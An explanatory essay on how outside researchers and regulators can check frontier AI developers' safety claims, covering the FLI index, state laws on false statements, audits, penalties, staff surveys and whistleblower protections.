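Of the nine developers in the index, Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with substantive submissions. Meta, xAI and Mistral made none, and the three Chinese companies are not based in G7 countries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have the three highest scores in the index, so the framework currently adds detail about the companies that already disclose the most.

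In September 2025 the OECD published a report by Perset and Fialho Esposito that brings the submissions together. The institute describes it as one of the first comparative views of how developers manage risk. The comparison can show which practices companies say they share, but it doesn't verify their statements. It is most like a table of unaudited maturity scores from a larger survey.

Researchers can check a company's public submission against its survey answers and safety reports. Agreement among them is weak evidence, though, because the same policy team may have written all three.

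### Making false answers costly

Since named developers can't be anonymous, the alternative is to give them a reason to fear making false statements. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly does this. It bans developers of the most advanced AI models from making "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk (DLA Piper, 2025). Large developers also may not make such statements about their published safety frameworks. The ban exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances.

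New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Davis Polk notes that it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it, again with an exception for good faith. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* adds that the state's attorney general can sue large developers over false statements or missing reports, but private citizens can't.

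These law firms describe the bans as covering statements in general, not only official filings. A developer might therefore break the law if it told the Future of Life Institute that its framework was fully in place while knowing that it was not. But a court could read the bans more narrowly, and many answers would fall outside them anyway. Almost half of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing policies, which may have too little to do with catastrophic risk or the safety framework to be covered.

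The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million, reduced from $10 million in an earlier draft, according to the California Legislature. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A fine alone deters a false statement only if:

*probability of a penalty × fine > gain from the false statement*

With a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $100,000. Under both laws, a large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*), so the expected cost is less than 0.02% of its revenue. Damage to its reputation could cost far more, but only if somebody discovers that the statement was false.

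Audits make discovery more likely. Illinois signed its own law, SB 315, in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California State Assembly. Such an audit can expose a broken promise, but a company that promised very little would pass easily.

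A regulator can also obtain answers that no company would give in a public survey. SB 53 requires large developers to report to a state agency on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The legislature removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The state therefore knows which company gave each answer and can punish false statements, but competitors can't see the answers and the public has to trust the state to check them.

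### Whether liability makes answers vaguer

Lawyers may respond to these laws by removing anything specific enough to be false. They could replace "We tested the model for 12 days" with "we take testing seriously", which is almost impossible to disprove. In its carefully drafted answer about notifying authorities of an unacceptable risk, Google DeepMind says it will "aim to share relevant information" where that would help safety, where appropriate, and subject to confidentiality.

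However, the survey can't show that liability caused this wording, because companies also have commercial reasons to avoid firm commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that safety frameworks rarely set measurable thresholds for action, a weakness it had also reported in earlier editions of its index. The first two editions appeared before California passed its law. The institute also found that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that legal duties can increase disclosure even if the wording becomes more cautious.

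A more serious risk is that companies will promise less. If the law requires a developer to follow its published framework, removing a difficult commitment is safer than breaking it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally when they approach dangerous thresholds. Some cited competitors' behaviour, so legal liability may have played little part, but the incentive to remove commitments will remain when the new laws take effect.

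Lawmakers can reduce vagueness by specifying what companies must report, provided the required facts are relevant to safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what every developer covered by the RAISE Act must publish with a new model, including its release date, supported languages and intended uses. A release date is specific but is not evidence of safety. California more usefully requires large developers to disclose the results of their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators.

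Survey designers can't compel anyone to answer, but they can treat a vague reply as no reply. Liability for false statements is probably worth some loss of detail, because a precise false statement may persuade readers that a dangerous system is safe, while a vague one tells them little. The loss would come mainly from honest companies volunteering less, and the good-faith exceptions should limit it.

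### Staff as a second source

Surveying employees makes the large-sample methods usable again. Even if a survey covers only nine companies, a single developer can have thousands of staff, so an outside researcher can offer them anonymity or ask indirect questions. Staff can also report events that contradict the company's official answer, such as a model going into broad internal use before its safety tests were finished.

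The Future of Life Institute's description of good practice includes an anonymised staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Non-response can make such a result almost meaningless. If 30% of staff respond and 80% of them agree, the true share among all staff could be from 24% to 94%. If the company runs the survey, frightened employees may not respond. If an outsider runs it without a staff list, former employees with grievances may be the easiest people to find, while current staff who own shares have a financial reason to protect the company's reputation.

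Researchers also have to distinguish reports from events, because forty employees who say they saw a rushed release may all be describing the same one. Asking for the month and type of system would help tell the releases apart, but in a small team those details could identify the respondent.

Whistleblowers can provide evidence that a survey can't, including internal documents. According to the California State Assembly, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter in June 2024 about AI companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. California's SB 53 now protects certain employees who tell authorities about violations of the law or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to send monthly updates to the person who reports one.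 Illinois has similar provisions. However, California's legislature removed contractors from the protection, so some people who test models may not be covered.

The number of public complaints is a poor measure of safety. The institute found no reported whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that staff have no complaints or that they are afraid to make them. It notes that China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers. Some complaints also have nothing to do with AI. One Google employee's whistleblowing case in London concerned a manager's personal conduct, and the judge dismissed all her claims.

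Assessors need this evidence even when a company has a written policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise the company) against a former director who had written a memoir.

Protected whistleblowing also makes false survey answers riskier, especially when many employees know the truth. If 20 people know that an answer is false, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 33%. With 100 people, it is 87%. Colleagues' decisions aren't independent, since one dismissal may deter everyone else from reporting. Even so, a survey designer should prefer questions whose answers are widely known inside the company. For example, hundreds of engineers may know whether a model was in general internal use before its outside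 tests finished, but only a few directors may know whether the board could really have stopped its release.
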